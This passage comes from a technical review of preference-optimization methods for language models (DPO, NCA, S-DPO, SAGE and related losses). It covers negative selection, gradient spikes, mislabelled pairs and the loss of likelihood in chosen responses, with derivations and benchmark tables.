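| Bottom-k | 50.8 | 35.3 | 8.11 |
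| Coreset | 52.4 | 39.4 | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6 | 37.9 | 7.96 |

Coreset's 4-point lead over bottom-k on the 500-question Arena-Hard is suggestive, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 is about the size of the sampling error. Both methods beat a best-against-worst baseline, which scores 47.6 and 34.6, but that baseline uses a different loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

None of these rules selects for negatives that the model is likely to write or that are rated close to the chosen response. Bottom-k takes the lowest-rated responses, so the coreset negatives must be rated at least as high on average. Switching from bottom-k to coreset selection therefore increases variety and slightly increases difficulty at the same time.

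The proof that Opt-Select is optimal makes the strong assumption that, if training drives one response's probability to zero, any other response's probability can be at most a constant times the semantic distance between the two. The proof exempts the best response from this limit, but in a real model, a chosen response that resembles the negatives would not be exempt.

For images, Li and colleagues compare their MISP-DPO selection with the simpler rule of choosing the three images most similar to the correct one. MISP-DPO represents each candidate by its difference from the correct image and compresses that difference with a small neural network. It favours candidates whose differences are large or hard for the network to reproduce, and avoids picking images that differ in the same way. The rule mostly selects for large, unusual differences, which is almost the opposite of selecting for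 similarity, though Li and colleagues call the chosen images hard negatives.

| Negative images | Hallucinated answers, 7B | Hallucinated answers, 3B | MMVP accuracy, 7B | MMVP accuracy, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 16.7% | 16.7% | 78.3 | 74.3 |
| Three most similar | 12.5% | 19.8% | 77.7 | 70.3 |
| MISP-DPO | 11.5% | 13.5% | 79.0 | 72.0 |

The models are from the Qwen 2.5 family. Similar images were no better than random ones overall. MISP-DPO did better than similar images in every column, though on the 7B model it led on hallucinations by one answer out of 96. The smaller model scored highest on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail, with random images as negatives. Two other variants in the study combine cropped or artificially noised images with negatives that MISP-DPO picked, so they provide little evidence about which selection rule is best.

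### Large errors and gradient spikes

Hard negatives produce larger gradients, but these may also make training less stable. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, try to separate useful large gradients from harmful ones. Their method, SAGE, trains with NCA on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

NCA pushes each response separately, so the derivation can start with one response. Let m be its implicit reward if it is the chosen response, or minus its implicit reward if it is the negative. The model is right about the response to the extent that m is large. With p = σ(m), the loss is −log p, its slope has size 1 − p, and its curvature is p(1 − p). If m increases by d, the loss changes by roughly

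−(1 − p)d + ½ p(1 − p)d²

The best d is the slope divided by the curvature, and it reduces the loss by (1 − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). Dropping the factor of 2 and adding a small constant ε to prevent division by zero gives the score:

(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

Ignoring ε, the score is 9 when p = 0.1, 1 when p = 0.5 and 0.11 when p = 0.9. Wu, Cai and colleagues say it favours "stable confident errors", where the model is badly wrong but the curvature is low, over uncertain cases near p = 0.5, where the curvature is highest.

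However, dividing by the curvature doesn't change the order, so ranking single responses by SAGE's score gives the same result as ranking them by their loss. Without ε, the score simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which always rises as p falls. With any positive ε, the score still rises as p falls.

The curvature matters only because SAGE adds the scores of the two responses in a pair. As a result, SAGE ranks a pair with one large error above a pair with two moderate ones. For example, a pair with responses at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 scores 9.1, while a pair with both responses at p = 0.3 scores 4.7. Adding the squared slopes alone would reverse the order, with scores of 0.82 and 0.98.

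SAGE then divides by the total length of the two responses, which may matter more. At the start of training every p is 0.5, so the score ranks pairs only by length, shortest first. Later, an error of 1 in a response's implicit reward raises its contribution from 1 to 2.7, but making a pair ten times as long divides its score by ten. SAGE keeps all the pairs at first and only 40% by the end, so it never selects on length alone, but short solutions probably have a large advantage throughout.

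#### The spikes

The evidence on stability comes from measuring the curvature of each pair's loss along its gradient in the model's parameters. A step counts as a spike if its gradient is more than twice the recent median size. Spikes occurred in 21% of the steps that included pairs from the highest-curvature quarter, compared with 5% of the steps that included pairs SAGE kept.

These numbers are less convincing than they look. A pair whose rewards are very sensitive to the parameters has both a large gradient and high measured curvature, so some association is built in. SAGE's score doesn't capture this sensitivity, because it uses only p and length. Each batch contained 16 pairs, so if the high-curvature quarter were mixed in at random, 99% of batches would include at least one high-curvature pair, and the two groups would share most of their steps. A fourfold difference therefore suggests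 the two rates come from different runs or stages of training.

Response length might explain the smoother training. The VL Norm study found that gradients from longer responses deviate more from the average, so a rule that favours short solutions would reduce spikes even if its curvature term had no effect.

#### The accuracy results

The next table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. The random subset contains as many pairs as SAGE uses.

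| Model | Before | All pairs | Random subset | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

SAGE leads on all four models, and the improvement is probably real but small. Its lead over all pairs on the 7B model is 2.4 points, but this shrinks to 0.9 without two of the eight tests, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Five repeated runs on the smallest model give better evidence. SAGE averaged 37.3 and all pairs averaged 36.1, with standard deviations of 0.6.

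Picking pairs by their current loss, which is close to SAGE without the division by length, scored 36.3 in a single run on the smallest model. Removing the curvature term from SAGE lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.9 points on the four tests reported, and removing the slope term lowered them by 0.8 to 2.3. On the two tests with the largest drops, 2.9 points is 8 problems out of 272 and 11 or 12 out of 395. These single runs aren't convincing evidence that curvature is the reason SAGE works.

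SAGE selects which pairs to train on, so its results don't show which negatives to keep in a list. The ranking of pairs changed a lot during training, with a rank correlation below 0.5 between steps 50 and 250. This finding should carry over to lists, where hard negatives picked before training will soon be out of date. SAGE's score would add little to the softmax loss because, for a negative with implicit reward s, it is approximately e^s, which already sets the negative's softmax weight. The score could still save compute by identifying negatives to leave out of the backward pass.

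### Close ratings give weak signals

The evidence so far mildly favours negatives the model finds likely. For negatives close in rating, it points the other way.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies which prompts are worth using. A prompt's preference variance is the variance of the probability that the first response beats the second, taken over pairs of responses drawn independently from the model. It is close to 0 if the responses are all about equally good and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if nearly every comparison is one-sided.

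They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most

C · (preference variance)^(1/3)

where C depends on β, the maximum response length and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. The proof splits the pairs at a threshold c. Pairs with p within c of one half contribute at most an amount proportional to c. The rest are rare when the variance is small, since Chebyshev's inequality limits their probability to the variance divided by c². Choosing the c that minimises the total gives the cube root.

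The bound doesn't apply to ordinary DPO. The proof draws both the chosen and the rejected response independently from the model, so neither is better on average, and for a tied pair the upward and downward pushes cancel. In real data, a judge picks the chosen response. At the start of DPO, every implicit reward is 0, so p is one half for every pair and the preference variance is 0. If the bound applied, the gradient would be zero, but DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the gradient.

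The judge's unreliability better explains why near-ties are less useful. If two responses' true rewards differ by 0.2, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the better one 55% of the time. DPO starts with a push of 0.5 in the direction of the label, so the average push toward the better response is only 0.05. By our calculation, it takes about 400 such pairs before the average push is twice its standard error. If the rewards differ by 2, the judge prefers the better response 88% of the time, and three pairs are enough. Each near-tie therefore gives a full-sized push but very little information about which response is better. If the two responses also share most of their text, their gradients largely cancel, so the push is weak as well.

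Guo and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance gave better models than training on the lowest half in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 trained on UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.2% for the top half, 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the bottom half. With prompts from Chatbot Arena, the figures were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any one gap. High-variance prompts have wider rating gaps between their best and worst responses, so the pairs that were easier by that measure were more useful.

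Training on only the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts matched training on all of them. The win rates were 37.0% for the subset and 36.5% for the best checkpoint trained on all the data, and the length-controlled rates were 34.3% and 32.5%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the subset is better, but the differences are within or close to the sampling error. A random 10% might also have done well, since DPO often learns most of what it can from a small part of the data. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much the selection helped. Guo and colleagues also describe UltraFeedback's labels as human annotations, although the ratings came from GPT-4.

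### Hard negatives that are really good responses

If the model ranks a negative above the chosen response, either the model or the label is wrong. A rule that selects such negatives will include both kinds, and training on a mislabelled one teaches the model to avoid a good answer.

Selecting hard negatives can quickly raise the share that are mislabelled. As an invented example, suppose 5% of negatives are actually better than the chosen response. Early in training, the model ranks 60% of these mislabelled negatives above the chosen response, along with 10% of the correctly labelled ones, so 24% of the negatives ranked above the chosen response are mislabelled. Later, when the model has learned most of the correct labels, those rates fall to 40% and 2%, and the mislabelled share rises to 51%. The problem should get worse as the model improves, because it has fewer real mistakes left to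 correct.

One remedy is to remove the responses most likely to be mislabelled, which is why Chen, Liu and colleagues dropped the second-ranked response from every list. This is sensible, but all their comparisons use lists without that response, so they don't show how much removing it helped. Removing it also leaves mistakes further down the ranking.

Another way to limit the damage from mislabelled responses is to sample negatives instead of always taking the hardest, so that one wrong label doesn't dominate a prompt. MC-PO does this, but with five candidates, always taking the hardest worked about as well, so there is no sign that mislabelled responses did much damage there. SAGE has less protection because its score rises steeply as the model disagrees more with a label, so it would rank a badly mislabelled pair near the top.

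SAGE can do this safely because its labels are unusually reliable. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so when the model confidently disagrees with a label, the model is usually wrong. In recommendation, the negatives include titles the user has never seen, and DynamicPO would keep such a title precisely when the model scores it as a plausible choice for the user. As with the earlier LastFM results, the hit ratio doesn't measure the resulting harm.

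For chat, the safest choice is probably a negative to which the model assigns high probability and which the judge rates well below the chosen response. In the running example, this favours C over B, as do LiPO-λ's weights midway through training. Researchers could test this directly by swapping the labels on a known share of pairs and comparing random, sampled and hardest negatives at each error rate. If selecting hard negatives stops helping at error rates typical of AI judges, developers should use them only where they can check the answers.

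## Whether good responses become less likely during training

Preference training can widen the gap between the chosen response and its negatives while making all of them less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability goes to other responses. In their terms, the displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

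### The same shift at every K

Adding the same constant c to every implicit reward for a prompt leaves a relative loss unchanged, however many negatives the loss includes. In the top-one softmax loss, for example, the factor e^c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. A model can therefore reach the same loss with the chosen response far more likely or far less likely than before.

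The length of the list can still matter because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. Suppose the listed responses have nearly all of the model's probability both before and after training. If some of them lose probability, others must gain it, so the response with the highest implicit reward can't have become noticeably less likely. If that is the chosen response, its probability must have stayed about the same or risen.

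In recommendation, the prompt lists the candidates, and Chen, Tan and colleagues report that 99.8% of S-DPO's answers on LastFM were valid. This suggests that the candidates hold nearly all of the probability, so a loss over all of them would leave little room for them to become less likely together. In chat, eight responses of several hundred tokens each have almost none of the total probability, so the probability of all eight can fall during training.

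### When a gradient step lowers the chosen response

A relative loss permits a fall but doesn't require one. What happens depends on the parameters that the responses share.

Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen response's implicit reward, and g_j the gradient for negative j. Let P be the upward push on the chosen response, and w_j negative j's share of the downward push, so that the shares sum to 1. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by

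step size × P × (g₊ − Σ w_j g_j)

To first order, the chosen response's implicit reward changes by the dot product of g₊ with this step:

step size × P × (|g₊|² − Σ w_j g₊·g_j)

Call g₊·g_j the overlap of negative j with the chosen response. The chosen response becomes less likely when

Σ w_j g₊·g_j > |g₊|²

that is, when the weighted average overlap exceeds the chosen response's own squared gradient norm. This applies to every relative loss that pushes up only the chosen response, including DPO, S-DPO and DMPO. K enters only through the weights. The condition describes one step on one prompt, so it leaves out the effects of other prompts in the batch and of AdamW's rescaling.

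The chosen response can become less likely only if at least one negative has a longer gradient than the chosen response, so similar gradients aren't enough. If all the gradients have the same length, no overlap can exceed |g₊|². If a negative's gradient is twice as long as the chosen response's, their overlap exceeds |g₊|² when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.5.

Longer responses and unlikely ones tend to have larger gradients. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, point out that the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit, the raw score before the softmax, is 1 minus its probability. Lowering a token's probability therefore makes the next push on it stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes their tokens likely and their gradients small, which leaves them more exposed to losing probability when training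 pushes rejected responses down.

A toy model shows how preference training can make a good response less likely. Suppose the model answers a question with No, Never or Yes, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An internal number, h, measures how negative the answer should be, and the three logits are h, 2h and −h, plus fixed constants. Training the model to prefer No to Never lowers h, because the logit for Never depends more strongly on h. As h starts to fall, the log-probability of Never falls by 1.1 per unit decrease in h and that of No falls by 0.1, while that of Yes rises by 1.9. The gap between No and Never widens as intended, but probability moves to Yes, the opposite answer.

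Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers, for ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and versions of Yes became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of yes, which is harmless.

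If we add Yes to the toy example as a second negative, with the same weight as Never, the step raises h by half a unit and the log-probability of No by 0.05. The log-probability of Never rises more, by 0.55, so a softmax loss would shift weight back to Never in later steps.

### What the condition predicts for longer lists

At the start of training, the negatives have equal weights, so only their average overlap matters. Drawing more negatives from the same source doesn't change the expected average but makes the average vary less from prompt to prompt. The table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen response's probability falls at the first step, assuming that |g₊|² is 1 and that overlaps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4.

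| Mean overlap | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 19% | 3% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 81% | 97% |

More negatives therefore help when making a typical negative less likely doesn't also make the chosen response less likely, and hurt when it does. If the negatives are all near-copies of one another, adding more changes nothing. Varied negatives should lower the risk that the chosen response becomes less likely, and negatives that resemble it should raise that risk.

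Later in training, the weights on the negatives differ. If the overlaps of B, C and D with A in the running example are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2 times A's squared gradient norm, their plain average is 0.83. This is below 1, so A's likelihood rises at first. Midway through training, the softmax puts 61% of the downward push on B, the weighted average becomes 1.19, and A's likelihood starts to fall. DMPO keeps the weights equal, so A's likelihood would still rise with the same overlaps. The softmax weighting that protects S-DPO from easy negatives could thus make displacement worse if hard negatives also overlap most with the chosen response.

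These are predictions. The closest evidence comes from pairs.

### Evidence from similar pairs

Razin and colleagues derived a score for predicting which pairs cause displacement. A hidden embedding is the vector the network computes at each position, just before turning it into probabilities for the next token. With H₊ as the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H₋ as the sum over the rejected one, the score is

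H₊·H₋ − |H₊|²

This has the same form as the overlap condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. It is an approximation because the derivation treats the embeddings as directly trainable and sets many coefficients to 1. The natural extension to several negatives is to average the scores using the weights w_j.

To test the score, they ran DPO separately on five sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score. Chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets and less likely in the higher-scoring ones, with the drop growing at every step up in score. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict these drops. The similarity that matters is evidently in the model's internal representations, and wording is a poor guide to it. High-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected responses, which fits the argument about gradient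 length.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) examined a single training step. The step made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the likelihood of an independently written response barely changed. This supports the assumption that overlap depends on similarity.

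Safety training with DPO can make models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better, and trained the models with DPO. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to raise that of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

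Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. When the responses came from a varied set of models and people labeled them, the chosen responses became more likely instead of less. That fits the prediction about varied negatives, although the dataset also differed in other ways.

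### Where NCA comes to rest

NCA stops pushing response i when its implicit reward reaches the level given in the section on statistical theory,

s_i = log(K · q_i)

where q_i is the response's target share. This follows from setting the push, q_i · σ(−s_i) − σ(s_i)/K, to zero, because σ(s_i)/σ(−s_i) equals e^(s_i). A response with an average target share, 1/K, rests at 0, which means the reference model's probability, and a chosen response with all the target weight rests at log K. A negative with no target weight has no resting point, and sinks under a push that fades as it falls.

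NCA anchors the chosen response's reward because its loss pushes the reward up when it is below log K and down when it is above. The upward push gets stronger as the reward falls further below log K.

The chosen response can still become less likely at the start of training, despite the anchor. When all the rewards are 0, NCA's pushes are proportional to DPO's, so the overlap condition applies to both. Suppose a single negative's overlap is 1.5 times |g₊|². The chosen response's likelihood then falls at first under either loss. By the time its reward is −0.1 and the negative's is −0.5, NCA pushes the chosen response up by 0.287 and the negative down by 0.189. The downward push multiplied by 1.5 is 0.283, which is smaller than the upward push, so the fall stops. DPO's two pushes stay equal, so under DPO the fall continues for as long as the overlap remains that large.

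The chosen response's log-probability may have to rise a long way to reach the resting point. With K = 4, it would have to rise by 13.9 at β = 0.1 and by 139 at the default β = 0.01. The 200-token response in the first section has a log-probability of −139, so a rise of 139 would give it a probability of 1. At the default setting, NCA keeps pushing the chosen response's log-probability up and seldom gets it near the resting point.

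### Likelihoods recorded during training

Chen, He and colleagues tracked the chosen response's likelihood and found that it fell under DPO and rose under NCA, with both pairs and rated lists. It also fell under InfoNCA, a relative loss that can use all four UltraFeedback responses, so three negatives were evidently not enough to prevent a fall.

They connect this to reasoning performance. They trained two models on UltraInteract, a dataset of better and worse solutions to reasoning problems, and averaged the scores on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

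| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

The larger model's biggest drops under DPO were on individual tests such as HumanEval, a coding test, where its score fell from 61.0 to 47.6 but rose to 62.8 under NCA. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that NCA does better because it keeps the correct solutions likely. This is plausible for the larger model, which they had already fine-tuned on UltraInteract's preferred solutions, so DPO was undoing something it had learned. For the smaller model, they started from an existing fine-tuned version without that step, so ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions may have given some of NCA's 11-point gain. All these runs used pairs, so they compare an absolute loss with a relative one but don't test the effect of K.

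S-DPO is the exception among the relative losses. Chen, Tan and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the chosen title kept rising on LastFM, and rose further and more steadily than under DPO with one negative. They see S-DPO as a potential remedy for falling likelihoods. But, as with the validation loss, S-DPO's larger initial gradient at the same learning rate could explain part of the difference. The task is also favourable, because the model gives nearly all its probability to a short list of titles, and random titles may overlap little with the right one. The result therefore doesn't show that using more negatives would stop likelihoods from falling in chat.

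In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small model, with DPO on an Anthropic dialogue dataset and measured how the log-likelihoods of different responses changed. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 11.90. A fall of that size makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The log-likelihood of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 and that of unrelated responses by 27.55, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

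They call this concentration on the most likely output the squeezing effect, a name from earlier work. It follows from the gradient of the softmax, because pushing down one token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. Per unit of step size, their log-probabilities change by +0.15, −0.55, −0.56 and −1.64. The second and third tokens become less likely although the data doesn't mark them as bad. If the same change carries over to similar positions in the chosen response, any of its tokens that weren't already the most likely at their position also become less likely.

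### Remedies

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a gate between 0 and 1, which falls toward 0 as the rejected response becomes unlikely. In one version, the gate depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. It is 0.92 when that mean is 0.15, 0.5 when the mean is 0.10, and 0.02 when the mean is 0.02. Under the overlap condition, a gate of 0.1 means the overlap has to be ten times as large as it would without the gate before the chosen response's probability falls.

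The table gives changes in log-likelihood on Pythia-410M. IPO trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses, while DPO keeps widening it. Cal-DPO also pulls each implicit reward towards a fixed target. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for every pair.

| Loss | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
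| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO has no gate but preserves the likelihood of the chosen responses nearly as well as Gate-DPO, which suggests that anchoring this likelihood is enough to stop it from falling. IPO reaches the same gap between chosen and rejected responses as Gate-DPO but still makes the chosen responses slightly less likely, so the smaller gap explains much of the improvement but not all.

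*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) attributes displacement to the missing normalising sum, Z(x). It adds a penalty that grows as the combined length-adjusted probability of the chosen and rejected responses moves away from its value under the reference model. If the rejected response's probability falls, the chosen response's probability has to rise to avoid the penalty. With this penalty, DPO kept the chosen responses' likelihood roughly constant on UltraFeedback. The sum could easily be extended to K responses, but a rise in one negative's probability could then offset a fall in another's, so the penalty would constrain the chosen response less.

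Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, replace the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a function f to the ratio t between a response's probabilities under the trained and reference models. They show that f must have its minimum at t = 1 or above to resist displacement. KL fails this condition because its function, f(t) = t log t, has its minimum at about t = 0.37. The paper doesn't prove that meeting the condition is enough to resist displacement.

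The SquaredPO loss uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, where t is a response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model. In effect, it divides β by t, so halving a response's probability doubles its β. The implicit reward is proportional to (log t)/t, which peaks at t ≈ 2.7. Once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference model, raising its probability further increases the loss. A 2.7-fold change is tiny for a response of many tokens, so SquaredPO keeps the model very close to the reference model.

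Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with those of the starting model.

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's collapse but hardly improves on the starting model. Its chosen responses still became less likely, though the drop was smaller than DPO's. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell during DPO's first training pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO.

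Noise-contrastive estimation is another way to fix the level. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats human-written responses as real data and the model's own responses as noise, then trains the model to classify each response separately. At the start, its pushes match those of the top-one softmax loss with the same number of negatives. They diverge later because SPACE pushes the human response up harder when its likelihood falls, even if the model's own responses fall just as far. In the paper's runs, the implicit reward of the human responses rose under SPACE and fell under SPIN, an earlier self-play method based on the gap between the two. Over five rounds, Mistral-7B's average on ten benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 52.4 with SPACE. With SPIN, it peaked at 49.3 in the third round and ended at 48.6.

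Razin and colleagues filter out similar pairs, which discards any useful information in them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, keep these pairs but change how the model learns from them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the parameters, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into a direction for the next step. A direction that does both exists unless the two responses' gradients point exactly the same way. So even when a pair overlaps heavily and DPO's step would make the chosen response less likely, a different step can make it more likely.

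Mao and colleagues study the extreme case, mathematics data in which two solutions may differ by one token. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the right digit and a wrong one, and training has brought their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05. The right digit is now 16 times as likely as the wrong one, but with β = 0.1 the gap in implicit reward is only 0.28, and DPO still gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.43. Their loss does not compare responses. Its gradient on each token is largest when the token's probability equals the reference model's, and shrinks as the probability moves away in either direction. On reasoning benchmarks, it harmed performance less than DPO did.

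### When a fall does harm

If a model's probability of answering "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the remaining probability goes to other cities, the model will usually be wrong. But a fall of 12 in the log-probability of an essay that starts at −139 makes no visible difference, because the model would never have written that exact essay anyway. The total probability of good essays is what matters, and one recorded example may be a poor guide to it.

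The fall can also be very uneven within a response. Im and colleagues measured how much each token's log-probability changed in Llama 3.1 after DPO. Most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in a response was typically about 10. One such drop can outweigh small gains on a hundred other tokens. They argue that this is how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

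In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) directly test the link between likelihood and quality. They trained two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, to prefer expert speech (either human recordings or a stronger synthesizer's output) to the models' own. They then measured the change in the expert speech's log-probability per token and the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong. APO-zero is another loss that treats the chosen and rejected responses separately. All the runs in the table use β = 0.1.

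| Model and expert | Loss | Change per token | Word errors before | Word errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | DPO | −0.348 | 3.87% | 4.59% |
| CosyVoice, recordings | NCA | +0.033 | 3.87% | 3.76% |
| CosyVoice, synthesizer | DPO | −0.318 | 3.87% | 3.27% |
| CosyVoice, synthesizer | NCA | +0.038 | 3.87% | 3.62% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | NCA | +0.018 | 9.50% | 9.71% |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50% | 11.78% |

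The first two rows are consistent with the idea that making good responses less likely harms the model. In the third row, DPO lowers the likelihood of the expert speech by nearly as much as in the first, yet the model's speech becomes easier to understand than with NCA. In the last row, the expert speech becomes more likely and the model gets worse. These are single results without significance tests, and some of the differences are small.

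Large falls in the likelihood of good responses came with worse output. With β = 0.01 and human recordings, DPO made each token of the expert speech about 32 times less likely on average, and its word error rate rose to 29.8%, compared with 3.7% for NCA at the same setting. The Reddit summaries show a similar progression. After one pass, DPO had lowered the likelihood of many chosen responses, but the model was, if anything, slightly better. After four passes, it was much worse.

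Chen, He and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and coding, where good responses are rare and staying close to them matters. They consider DPO a better fit for tasks such as summarising and role-play, where the chosen response is only the better of two. This seems sensible, and refusals of dangerous requests seem to belong in the first group. A model can refuse in many ways, but Razin and colleagues' results show that when training makes a refusal less likely, compliance can become more likely. For tasks in the first group, sampling new responses and counting how many are acceptable is safer than relying on the likelihood of the recorded ones.

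### Does K itself make a difference?

No study covered here tracks the chosen response's likelihood while varying only K. The sweeps on UltraFeedback, with up to four responses, and on LastFM, with up to fifteen negatives, report scores rather than likelihoods. S-DPO's reward curves come closest, but the two runs they compare differ in more than K.

SPACE includes a similar sweep with an absolute loss. Wang and colleagues used one, three or seven of the model's own responses for each human response (K = 2, 4 or 8). The benchmark averages were 50.2, 51.3 and 51.1 after the first round, and all three were 51.8 after the third. Each round of training took 3.2, 6.8 and 12.2 hours, respectively. The paper does not report how the likelihood of the human responses changed with K.

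The missing experiment would keep the chosen responses and the pool of negatives fixed, draw one, three or seven negatives from the pool (K = 2, 4 or 8), and tune the learning rate separately for each K. It would record the log-probability of the chosen responses and of other good responses that never appear in training. Measuring the gradient overlaps at the start would show whether the condition above predicts the prompts for which the chosen response becomes less likely. With a relative loss and negatives drawn at random from one pool, the condition predicts that the average fall per unit of push will change little with K, at least early in training. If the fall were clearly smaller at K = 8 than at K = 2, this simple account would not fully explain it.
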